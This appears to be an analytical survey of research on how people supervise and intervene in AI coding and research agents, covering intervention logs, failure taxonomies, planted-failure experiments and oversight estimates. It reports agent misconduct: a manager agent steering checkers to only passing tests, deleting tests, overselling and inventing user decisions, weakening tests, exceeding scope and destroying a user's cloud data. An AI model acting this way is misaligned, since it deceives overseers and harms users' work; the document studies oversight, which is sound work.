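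All 29 interventions were answers to requests from the system, not interruptions, and a count that excludes answers to an agent's questions would omit some of them. But the person often overruled the agents. During the pocketpy translation, for example, the system suggested accepting 35 passing tests out of 44, and the person insisted on all 44.

Wang and colleagues sort 26 of the interventions into four categories. Ten clarified the task, for instance by explaining that success meant passing every test. Seven clarified the workflow, often by telling the system to carry on without a limit on rounds. Six corrected misbehaviour, such as a testing agent deleting 21 tests it should have copied. Only three were design decisions, including which unsafe system functions to drop from the Rust version. Three more interventions, outside these categories, dealt with technical faults such as timeouts.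 The researchers think better instructions could in principle have prevented most of the interventions other than the design decisions.

The 29 interventions were unevenly spread. The published log shows none during planning, 6 while the system was removing features, and 23 during translation. Twelve shared a step with at least one other intervention. Four of wren's eight came at a single step, where the system first asked whether passing 484 of 526 tests was enough. The translating agent then produced analysis instead of code for three rounds, and two more corrections came after a restart. Someone supervising such a project can expect long quiet periods and then several requests close together.

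The number of interventions also depends on how the system is configured. Three happened because the work reached a limit of ten rounds, so a higher limit would have delayed or avoided them. In several answers, the person also told the system to handle similar cases by itself in future, which would reduce the number of later interventions.

The researchers repeated the translations without gradually removing features. The person then had to step in 12 times instead of 4 for mujs, 13 instead of 8 for wren, and 6 instead of 1 for each of awk and gnu-bc. For picoc the number fell from 4 to 2, but the translation was worse.

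The first attempt at pocketpy without the gradual method had no human interventions. The manager agent judged the task too complex and gave up after 5.4 hours, with 11 of 83 tests passing. The researchers disabled the option to give up and tried again. The second attempt had two interventions and passed 50 tests, but the manager started telling the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. Few interventions can therefore mean that a system has stopped reporting its difficulties.

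Reboot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and the researchers translated each program once with the full method. A current model would probably get stuck at different points, and another run with the same model could produce a different number of interventions.

### A materials study that lasted weeks

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project with fewer interventions. Its agents investigated how molecules involved in making methanol affect the position of zinc atoms in a copper-zinc catalyst. The work took about two weeks and 13,679 tool calls, and produced a complete manuscript. People could intervene only by sending the system a message or by approving or rejecting a proposal, and the system logged every intervention. They weren't allowed to edit files directly, which avoids the problem of unlogged edits in ordinary coding logs.

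The researchers count 16 interventions and divide them into two groups:

*H* = *H*<sub>cap</sub> + *H*<sub>run</sub>

Four interventions fell into the paper's category of one-time capability building (*H*<sub>cap</sub>), which means teaching the system something it can reuse. People told the system which hardware to use for calculations of different sizes, stopped it from killing other processes on shared machines, fixed a fault in restarting calculations, and set a rule for discarding physically unreliable results. The system stored each fix as a reusable procedure, and none of the problems came up again.

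*H*<sub>run</sub> is the oversight that every new project needs. It includes the remaining 12 interventions: the initial research question, two changes of goal and nine decisions at points where the project could go in different directions. Those nine came throughout the project, from choosing a proposal to signing off the manuscript's claims. In one of them, a person moved computing time from a low-priority calculation to a new series that overturned one of the draft's main claims.

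Fei and colleagues argue that only *H*<sub>run</sub> measures how independently the system works, because the human effort needed to build capabilities, *H*<sub>cap</sub>, shrinks towards zero as later projects reuse the fixes. The distinction is useful for any team whose first weeks with an agent are full of setup problems. But the evidence comes from one project. A second project might bring new technical faults, so *H*<sub>cap</sub> may fall more slowly than they expect.

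The total of 16 is also high, because stating the research question starts the run instead of changing its course, and an approval that lets a plan go ahead isn't an intervention. Excluding the initial question leaves 15 interventions, and also excluding all nine decisions leaves 6. The rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.1 interventions per thousand tool calls.

It can be unclear who made a correction. One calculation restarted from a damaged file and kept looping while it occupied a graphics processor. The paper's main text credits the system with diagnosing the fault, but an appendix refers to a human diagnosis, and the fix appears in the list of human interventions. A log of who first noticed the problem and who proposed the repair would have resolved the ambiguity.

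### Operations work

Operations teams, which keep servers, networks and other live systems running, already record incidents carefully, so they ought to be a good source of intervention logs. But the published studies mostly report how much work the agents save.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that handle network incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. For well-understood types of failure, they resolve over 90% of incidents without a person, in minutes instead of hours. An organisation can give the agents five levels of authority, from suggesting actions to improving their own procedures. How often people override the agents helps determine whether the agents move up a level, and a pattern of overrides can lead to a demotion. Microsoft must therefore be counting overrides, but Malik doesn't publish the count. The 90% figure also leaves out unfamiliar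 failures, which still go to people and presumably require most of the difficult interventions.

At Adobe, agents investigate alerts about faulty content on e-commerce pages. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that the agents automate three of the four steps an on-call engineer used to do, and calls this a 75% reduction in effort. The engineer still corrects and republishes the content. Each such alert therefore ends in what this report calls a planned takeover, so the intervention rate would be 100% even if the agents made no mistakes.

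*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed a team of eight on-call engineers through two eight-week phases. In one phase, an agent was active on every incident and proposed changes to the team's runbooks, the written procedures for known problems. The engineers made the decisions throughout. The deployment was long but consisted of many separate incidents with a person in charge, so it offers little evidence about how often people would step into an unattended run.

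*SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to continuous operations. Its agent runs at fixed intervals to inspect a live application and keeps its workspace between runs. But it is a benchmark for the agent, and its "interventions" are the agent's own repairs to the application, not human interventions.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, Claude rated routine checks of system health an average of 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, on scales from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk. People seem more willing to let agents monitor a system alone than change it alone, although these scores are a model's judgements of isolated actions. There seems to be no comparable public log for an agent running a business.

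### How little is known about long runs

The translations and the materials study together cover only seven projects and 45 interventions, even by the researchers' own generous counts. In each case, a research team supervised a system it had built and knew well. An ordinary user might need more time to understand a request for help, or accept a poor result that the researchers rejected.

The large data sets provide less evidence about interruptions in long turns than their size suggests. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of SWE-chat's user messages as of its sessions, the collection contains about 160 Claude Code turns longer than 55 minutes. At the average interruption rate, people would have interrupted about seven of them. The true number could be much higher because long turns leave more time to intervene, but Baumann and colleagues don't report interruptions by turn length.

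There is least evidence about people who watch a long run and decide to stop it without being asked. The translation log contains no such case, because every intervention followed a request. The materials study may contain a few, but its list doesn't give times or show which corrections people made unprompted.

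## Why people step in

People mostly step in because the agent isn't doing what they wanted, or is doing it badly. Interventions over danger are much rarer, probably between 2% and 10% of the total in ordinary coding sessions. These shares depend on how researchers sort the interventions, because people rarely tell an agent why they stepped in. Baumann and colleagues sorted pushbacks only by form, and people can correct an agent for almost any reason. Tang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to sort interventions by cause, using 20,574 sessions from the combined SpecStory and SWE-chat collections.

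### From chat logs to labelled episodes

The study's unit of analysis is an episode, defined as a breakdown between developer and agent that the developer objected to in the chat. The agent may have disobeyed an explicit instruction or misjudged what the developer meant. A breakdown doesn't count as an episode if the developer fixed the code without objecting in the chat.

Before analysing the logs, the researchers shortened them. They kept every user message in full but cut the middle out of long agent turns, leaving up to 5,000 characters of each turn in short sessions and only 500 in very long ones. The shortened logs therefore left out most of what an agent did during a long run. When the researchers extracted episodes again from the uncut logs of 30 sessions, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 82%.

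The language model GPT-5.4 then read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. It wrote one record for each episode it found, 29,896 in total, each with a description and numbered quotations.

Many of the records from the model's first pass were wrong. The researchers read 100 of them and found two typical errors. In some, the model had applied its own standards and flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't complained about. In others, it had recorded a failure that the log couldn't show, such as not carrying out a task that may have been done outside the chat. The researchers gave the model a list of such errors for a second pass, which kept 16,118 records, or 54%, so stopping after the first pass would have nearly doubled the count. In a test, removing the list raised the share kept from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 extra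 records that the researchers read were false.

Two people checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the pipeline an average score of 1.77, on a scale where 2 meant it had found every episode.

Finally, the model labelled each episode by the form of the breakdown, its cause, the damage and the resolution. On 100 episodes that two researchers had labelled by hand, it was right about the form in 84% of cases, the cause in 72% and the severity of the damage in 64%. The two researchers agreed with each other about the cause only 65% of the time, and the chat often doesn't show it, so better models may not identify causes much more accurately.

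### What developers object to

The percentages below add up to more than 100 because an episode can have more than one form. "Editor" means agents built into a code editor, such as Cursor, and "command line" means agents that developers run in a terminal, such as Claude Code.

| What went wrong | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a developer's constraint | Kept asking for confirmation after being told not to | 38% | 32% | 49% |
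| Misread the developer's intent | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | Declared ten out of ten tasks complete, but the feature failed in use | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | Treated errors in the source files as a caching problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
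| Did more than the developer asked | Changed the slide format when asked why one slide looked different | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Made an operating error | Used a command that the developer's terminal didn't accept | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The violations in the largest category range in seriousness from ignoring an existing to-do list to running a destructive command without permission. Misread intent is partly the developer's doing, since in 44% of those episodes the developer had left something important out of the request and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. The count of inaccurate reports includes only those that somebody caught.

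Developers objected less often to command-line agents than to agents in editors (0.05 versus 0.13 episodes per user message). But when they did object, it was more often because the agent had broken a constraint and less often because its code was faulty. Command-line developers tend to hand over broader jobs, which may need more rules and give the agent more chances to break one. The two groups also use different agents for different work, so the interface may not be the cause. The same differences appear in the SpecStory data alone, but are smaller.

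Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Better models probably contributed, but command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, also became more common. Constraint violations grew as a share of episodes in both settings, while the share involving faulty code fell overall. The share involving inaccurate reports rose overall, but the rise wasn't statistically significant within either setting, so the shift towards command-line agents may explain it.

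The same problems often recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session there had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% after a session without one. Operating errors recurred most strongly, which is consistent with a lasting cause, such as an agent not knowing which terminal it is using. A standing instruction might prevent many of these repeated corrections.

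Only 9% of episodes (1,504) had a resolution visible in the chat. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The self-correction figure is an undercount because the researchers collected only episodes in which the developer objected, so a mistake that the agent repaired before anyone complained would usually not be in the data. The takeover figure is also an undercount. Takeovers were most common, at 13%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

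### Coding a real episode

In one published episode, a developer asked the agent to help add passwordless login to an app that kept its user accounts in Amazon's Cognito service. The agent edited the configuration files for Terraform, a program that creates and changes cloud infrastructure. Its change replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data. The developer objected angrily. An error message then showed that another change would have deleted the store again. The developer reverted the code, recovered what they could by hand, and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan a safe recovery.

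| Axis | Label |
|---|---|
| Form | Violated a developer's constraint |
| Cause | Failed to follow a clearly received instruction |
| Damage | Hard to reverse, outside the project |
| Resolution | Unknown |

The damage label is clearly right, but the first two are debatable. The codebook reserves this form for explicit constraints, and the quoted messages contain no earlier instruction to leave the account store alone. The episode's description describes only a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. Another coder could reasonably have chosen faulty code or a misdiagnosis. The form label also puts this episode in the same category as one in which an agent asked for confirmation too often. Anyone looking for dangerous episodes has to search by the damage label, which the model got wrong most often.

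### Reasons that involve no failure

Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns, so their data can't show how often people step in when nothing is wrong. Anthropic had Claude infer the reason for each of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code from the surrounding session, then grouped similar reasons.

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
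| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic didn't list the reasons for the remaining 32% of interruptions. At least 19% of interruptions, those in the last three rows, don't imply that the agent failed. Some in the first row may not either, since a person who supplies missing context may be correcting their own omission.

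People may also stop an agent because they are losing track of the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) built a framework for supervision by observing 19 experienced developers, then applied it to public Reddit discussions. They found that developers have to do three things throughout a task: keep the agent to their intent, enforce quality beyond finishing the task, and keep understanding what the agent has done. The need to understand the work is a good reason to pause an agent even when it is working perfectly, but none of the schemes discussed here has a category for it.

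Another way to learn about reasons is to ask. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Each could select several reasons for intervening:

- 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.
- 54% had done so because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach.
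- 51% had done so because it changed more than they requested.
- 35% had done so because it was about to modify files it shouldn't touch.
- 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The order is broadly the same in the chat logs, where problems of intent and instruction also come first. But the survey counts each person once per reason, so someone who stopped one risky command in a month and corrected a hundred misunderstandings adds equally to both rows. Rare reasons therefore look more common than they are as a share of interventions.

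### Why the categories do not line up

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents a fourth scheme, built from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. A language model found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. The largest group, at 29%, covers agents that ran without making progress, used too many resources or stopped too early. In 27% of the descriptions, the agent failed to follow instructions or plans. In 17% it gave a false account of its work or surroundings, and in 16% it exceeded its authority or did less than it was authorized to do.

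The difficulty of comparing these schemes is clear if one tries to code a single event in all of them. Ines's interruption over the column order would probably receive these labels:

| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Misread the developer's intent, because of an underspecified instruction |
| Anthropic | Provided missing technical context or corrections |
| Wu and colleagues | The agent changed more than requested |
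| Mittal and colleagues | Unsanctioned scope expansion |
| Baumann and colleagues | Interruption, with no cause |

All four approaches are defensible. Tang and colleagues try to explain the agent's mistake, while Anthropic describes what the person was trying to do. Wu and colleagues record what developers remember, and Mittal and colleagues record problems that annoyed people enough to post about them.

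The schemes also leave out different things. The Reddit study excluded simple failures of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, so it has no direct counterpart to faulty code. Tang and colleagues have no category for slowness or cost, which is the largest group on Reddit and the second most common listed reason for interruptions. A developer who stops a slow agent and types nothing won't appear in their data.

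These differences can even reverse a trend. In the chat logs, constraint violations grew as a share of episodes, but on Reddit, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reports between January 2025 and June 2026. Agents may not have become any better or worse at following instructions, though. Shares have to add up to 100%, and the share of complaints about wasted time and resources grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month over that period, while the share of instruction failures fell by 0.93 points a month. The growth in complaints about waste could therefore account for up to about two thirds of the decline in instruction failures.

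### How much of it concerns danger

Danger here means actual or threatened harm beyond the code the agent is working on, such as lost data, leaked secrets or unwanted changes to a live system. No source measures this directly, but several give partial evidence.

In 90.5% of episodes in the chat logs, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.5%, the agent damaged something, but three quarters of that damage was to the code or the task itself, typically a broken build. Other damage occurred in about 330 episodes, or 2.1% of the total. The share was roughly 1.5% in editors and 3.2% on the command line, where agents more often deploy software and call outside services. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. The severity labels are not very reliable, but that share stayed below 2% when the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model,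 Claude Opus 4.8.

The 2.1% figure probably understates the overall danger because it includes only harm that happened. If a developer objects in time, the only loss is effort. The Reddit reports include more near misses. In those reports, bypassed security controls, exposed information and consequential actions taken without asking make up 8% of the failures. That figure may be too high, since people are more likely to post about an agent that leaked customers' names than about one that misnamed a variable.

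None of the five reasons in Anthropic's table concerns danger, though some of the unlisted 32% might. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries of conversations sometimes overstate safety problems. If the interruption analysis also overstated them, the lack of a danger category among the common reasons is mild evidence that people rarely interrupt because of danger.

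The case records of long runs are consistent with this pattern but are far too small a sample to confirm it. Of the 45 interventions in the translation projects and the materials study, only one clearly concerned harm outside the project. In that case, people stopped the agents from killing other processes on shared machines.

Danger therefore seems to account for 2% to 10% of interventions, with 5% as a rough central guess. Of the labels in the chat logs, about 58% concern direction or preference (broken constraints, misread intent and doing too much), and 42% concern faulty work or inaccurate reports. Interruptions involve convenience more often, but in SWE-chat they are only about a tenth as common as pushbacks, so they have little effect on the overall split. If danger accounts for 5%, dividing the rest in these proportions gives perhaps 55% for direction, preference or convenience and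 40% for ordinary faults.

This estimate leaves out refusals at permission prompts, where one would expect people to stop risky commands. If refusals were included, the share of interventions prompted by danger would probably be higher. But people don't always read the prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, the figure was 70%, compared with 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how freely they approve actions.

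People may rarely step in over danger because danger is rare, or because they miss it. Mittal and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of failures from 23 categories. The categories that people rated as more serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). About half of the ratings were for failures the person had never experienced, so the result partly reflects what people imagine. Still, intervention logs probably underrepresent serious failures.

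### What a stated reason proves

Ines's message about the columns is good evidence of what she wanted, but it doesn't give her reason or what prompted her to act at that moment. The agent made its mistake because she had never told it that the order mattered. If the records have a single field for "cause", an analyst may merge her reason, the trigger and the explanation for the agent's mistake.

In the chat logs, the cause label refers to the agent's mistake. The model couldn't determine a cause for 27% of episodes. It labeled another 36% "instruction-following failure", which the codebook uses when nothing more specific fits. That label doesn't explain why the agent failed to follow the instruction, so around 60% of episodes lack a useful explanation.

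Anthropic warns researchers that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question demands one, even when there is little evidence for it, and recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". This matters particularly for interruptions, because a person can press Escape and close the window without giving a reason. A model may then record that the person "received enough help to go on alone" when they gave up.

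Asking people later has its own problem, because they may not mention failures they experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, participants recognised failures from all 23, and how often people had mentioned a category unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it. The clearest case was excessive flattery, which 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced but nobody had brought up. The survey of 203 developers gave people a list of reasons, which helps with this problem, but they still had to remember a month of work.

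The reasons people give for stepping in tend to match when they want the agent to check with them. Wu and colleagues found that 63% of developers who had intervened over excess time or cost wanted the agent to check in when it went over its expected budget, compared with 20% of the others. People who had corrected misunderstandings were also more likely to want the agent to ask when instructions were ambiguous. There was no such link for risky commands, perhaps because people want warnings about those whether or not they have stopped one before.

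Researchers can also test whether an inferred reason predicts anything. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) took 89 recorded sessions and used a language model to identify the actions each user had pushed back on. They then replayed the sessions with two agents, one told to repeat those actions and one told to avoid them, while a simulated user based on the recording responded. The score rewarded meeting the user's goals with few messages. The agent that avoided the disputed actions did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. If the model had badly misidentified what users objected to, avoiding those actions should have helped less. However, the simulated user was based on the same recordings, so it could reflect the same mistakes about what the real person wanted.

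The most direct remedy is to ask people why they are stepping in when they do it. Mittal and colleagues suggest a lightweight tool for flagging unexpected behaviour during the work. After an interruption, a team could show a few options, such as "wrong direction", "too slow", "looked risky" and "I'll do it myself", and let people skip the question. The answers would be incomplete, and a tired developer might always click the first option. But even a few hundred answers would let the team check how often a model infers the same reason from the transcript alone.

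## Failures that nobody stops

In October, Ines's export job will send one hour's orders to the accounts department twice, and nothing in her session log marks the edit that caused it. A team can find failures like this by planting known failures and counting how many of them people catch, by rereading old sessions for problems nobody objected to, or by waiting for damage and tracing it back to the run. Almost all the published evidence comes from laboratory tasks and ordinary sessions with short turns, so it supports only rough guesses about runs that last many hours.

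### Planting dangerous commands

A team that plants failures can calculate a catch rate, because it knows how many there were to catch. Anthropic published the largest experiment of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

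People refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

Late in a session, the testers refused an obviously dangerous command only 5% of the time, which may mean that hardly anyone was still reading. That rate is only slightly higher than in everyday use, where Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts and most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Someone who approves everything without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

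Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve every kind of request readily. Approving too readily seems to be a problem specific to frequent, small requests, and even developers who review code carefully often approve actions without reading them.

The artificial setting could have made the testers more or less careful than people at work. They had no code or customers of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. People would probably miss more harmful commands in real sessions, where these often have a plausible purpose, such as freeing disk space by deleting a folder that turns out to hold the only copy of something.

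Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures when it announced that the automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and it reported in the same post that business customers who adopted the check ship about 25% more pull requests. The post doesn't list the planted commands or give the number of harmless commands blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The check is clearly more selective than that in practice, since only about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto include a block. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his weblog the next day that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still misses 11% of the commands.

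The gap between 14% and 89% is so large that these problems seem unlikely to reverse it. The exact figure for people is much less certain, so a team shouldn't assume its own members would catch one dangerous command in seven.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages depend on how many sessions of each kind the systems flagged. For example, 24 sessions of each kind with such harm would produce the same figures if the systems had flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones. Users also chose their own permission mode, so the two groups may have done different work.

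### Planting faults in finished work

People overseeing long runs mostly review finished work, which is a different task from judging a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code that an agent had just written. Each of 36 programmers used the agent to build six small Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions, and for another two it contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail. For the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functionality.

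The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners 17%, but these groups are small. Programmers who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

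People who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high as when they fixed the defect. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find what they missed. Asking how thoroughly they checked is slightly more useful, because people tended to rate themselves as more thorough than usual on tasks where they caught the defect.

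Time was a better sign of whether programmers fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An analyst who treats a lack of keystrokes as inattention could therefore mistake careful reviewers for careless ones.

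A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, though, and overall the programmers fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. There is somewhat better evidence that people learn from seeing their results. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people how they had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the rise. A team that plants faults should probably still show people what they missed, even though this makes later catch rates less typical of everyday work.

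A team can use such a catch rate to estimate how many real defects get through. If reviewers catch 39% of planted defects and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 100 real defects, of which about 60 escaped. This works only if the planted defects are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange because people can plant only defects they have thought of. Small experiments also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 19% to 64%.

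### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A team that can't plant failures can have two reviewers examine the same work separately, then use the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of failures. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch another batch and check what share is marked.

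Suppose one reviewer finds *A* failures, the other finds *B*, and *M* failures appear on both lists. If the second reviewer finds the same share of the first reviewer's failures as of all *N* failures, then *M*/*A* = *B*/*N*, which gives

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M*

We can test this formula on Anthropic's experiment because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Anthropic reported that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction.

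| | Person caught it | Person missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check caught it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check missed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Someone who knew only what the check and the testers had caught would estimate the total as 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands. Together the two had caught 943, so the estimate implies that 35 commands were missed by both. The actual number was 110.

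The formula fails here because the check and the people tended to miss the same commands. People caught 14.6% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. This makes the overlap *M* larger than it would be if their catches were independent, and since *M* is in the denominator, the estimate of *N* is too low. The estimate is also sensitive to chance because it depends heavily on the six commands that only people caught, though even with twelve, the formula would have given only 70 commands missed by both.

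A capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum unless there is good reason to think the reviewers have different weaknesses. Two copies of the same model, or two colleagues with the same checklist, will probably miss many of the same failures, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer looks only for security problems and the other only for wrong totals, because their lists will hardly overlap.

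It helps to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Ines could have read the code and also run the export job on a full year of past orders, which would have included the night when the clocks went back.

### Rereading old sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026), Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, had a language model reread about 8,600 coding sessions. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. One behaviour Transluce looked for was overselling, where the agent leads the user to believe its work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Overselling matters a great deal in long runs because the agent's final report may be most of what a person reads.

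The judge model, Claude Opus 5, collected the agent's claims about its work and looked for matching evidence in the transcript, such as a test run or an error message. It flagged a claim if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. It didn't flag a claim if the agent had admitted the specific gap or the claim was too trivial to mislead anyone.

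Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as an unreviewed change going live. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen design questions through a broken tool and got only empty answers. It made up an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page the link was on.

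Transluce's staff tried the judge on 100 random sessions, read cases it had labelled severe, compared its results with a small set of human labels and rewrote its instructions. They then had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe finding and decide whether to overturn it, and they revised the instructions again where the two models disagreed. These checks mainly targeted false alarms among the severe cases. They also instructed the judge not to label a case severe when the evidence was unclear, so the severe rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

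The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86, and overselling of any degree in 34.7%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 5.7%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the users, models and tasks. More than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so the current rate may differ. Transluce also found that agents sometimes weakened the tests or reviews meant to check their work.

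Users sometimes notice overselling. In the case of the invented design decisions, the user soon asked where the answers had come from. Transluce didn't count how often users noticed, but Tang and colleagues found about 3,700 objections to inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of those sessions contained one. If the two collections were alike, roughly half or more of the sessions with overselling would have passed without an objection. But the collections overlap only partly, and Transluce's broader count includes small exaggerations that many developers wouldn't bother to correct.

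The judge could miss failures too. Transluce found it hard to detect what an agent had left out, because that requires checking the whole transcript, and the judge couldn't see the full codebase. A search for overselling would have missed the doubled hour in Ines's job, because her agent correctly reported that all tests passed. To find an honest mistake like that, a reader has to check the code itself.

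In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied chats instead of agent runs, using 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They counted a failure as invisible if something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it. Of the 62,557 conversations with a failure, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% only visible ones, and 9% both.

The 79% figure is a poor guide to what people notice. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures was 50%. Even this may be too high. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a clear solution, and some of those users had probably got what they needed.

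The two models that labeled failures may also have made the same errors. They agreed on 94% of the labels, but both worked from the same summary of signals, such as "user corrects AI", that models had extracted from each conversation. If the summary omitted a problem, both would probably miss it. Capture-recapture has the same weakness, since two reviewers who tend to miss the same problems appear more reliable than they are.

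To see whether the results still held, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because each conversation had only one user message. The study therefore provides good evidence that models fail less often, but little evidence about whether people have become better at noticing failures. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, so programmers may complain more than other users.

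### Tracing damage back to the run

Some faults show up only after the session, when a program scans the code or something breaks. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns known to be insecure, on the code before and after each commit in SWE-chat. They counted the new warnings in the files that the commit changed. They define vibe coding as sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed lines.

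| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Almost entirely the agent (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many warnings per line as commits written by people. In one example, an agent inserted text from outside the program directly into a shell command, so anyone who controlled that text could have run their own commands.

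All these warnings got past whatever review the developer did before committing. Vibe coders pushed back about as often as other developers, but they may have been checking whether the program worked rather than whether it was secure.

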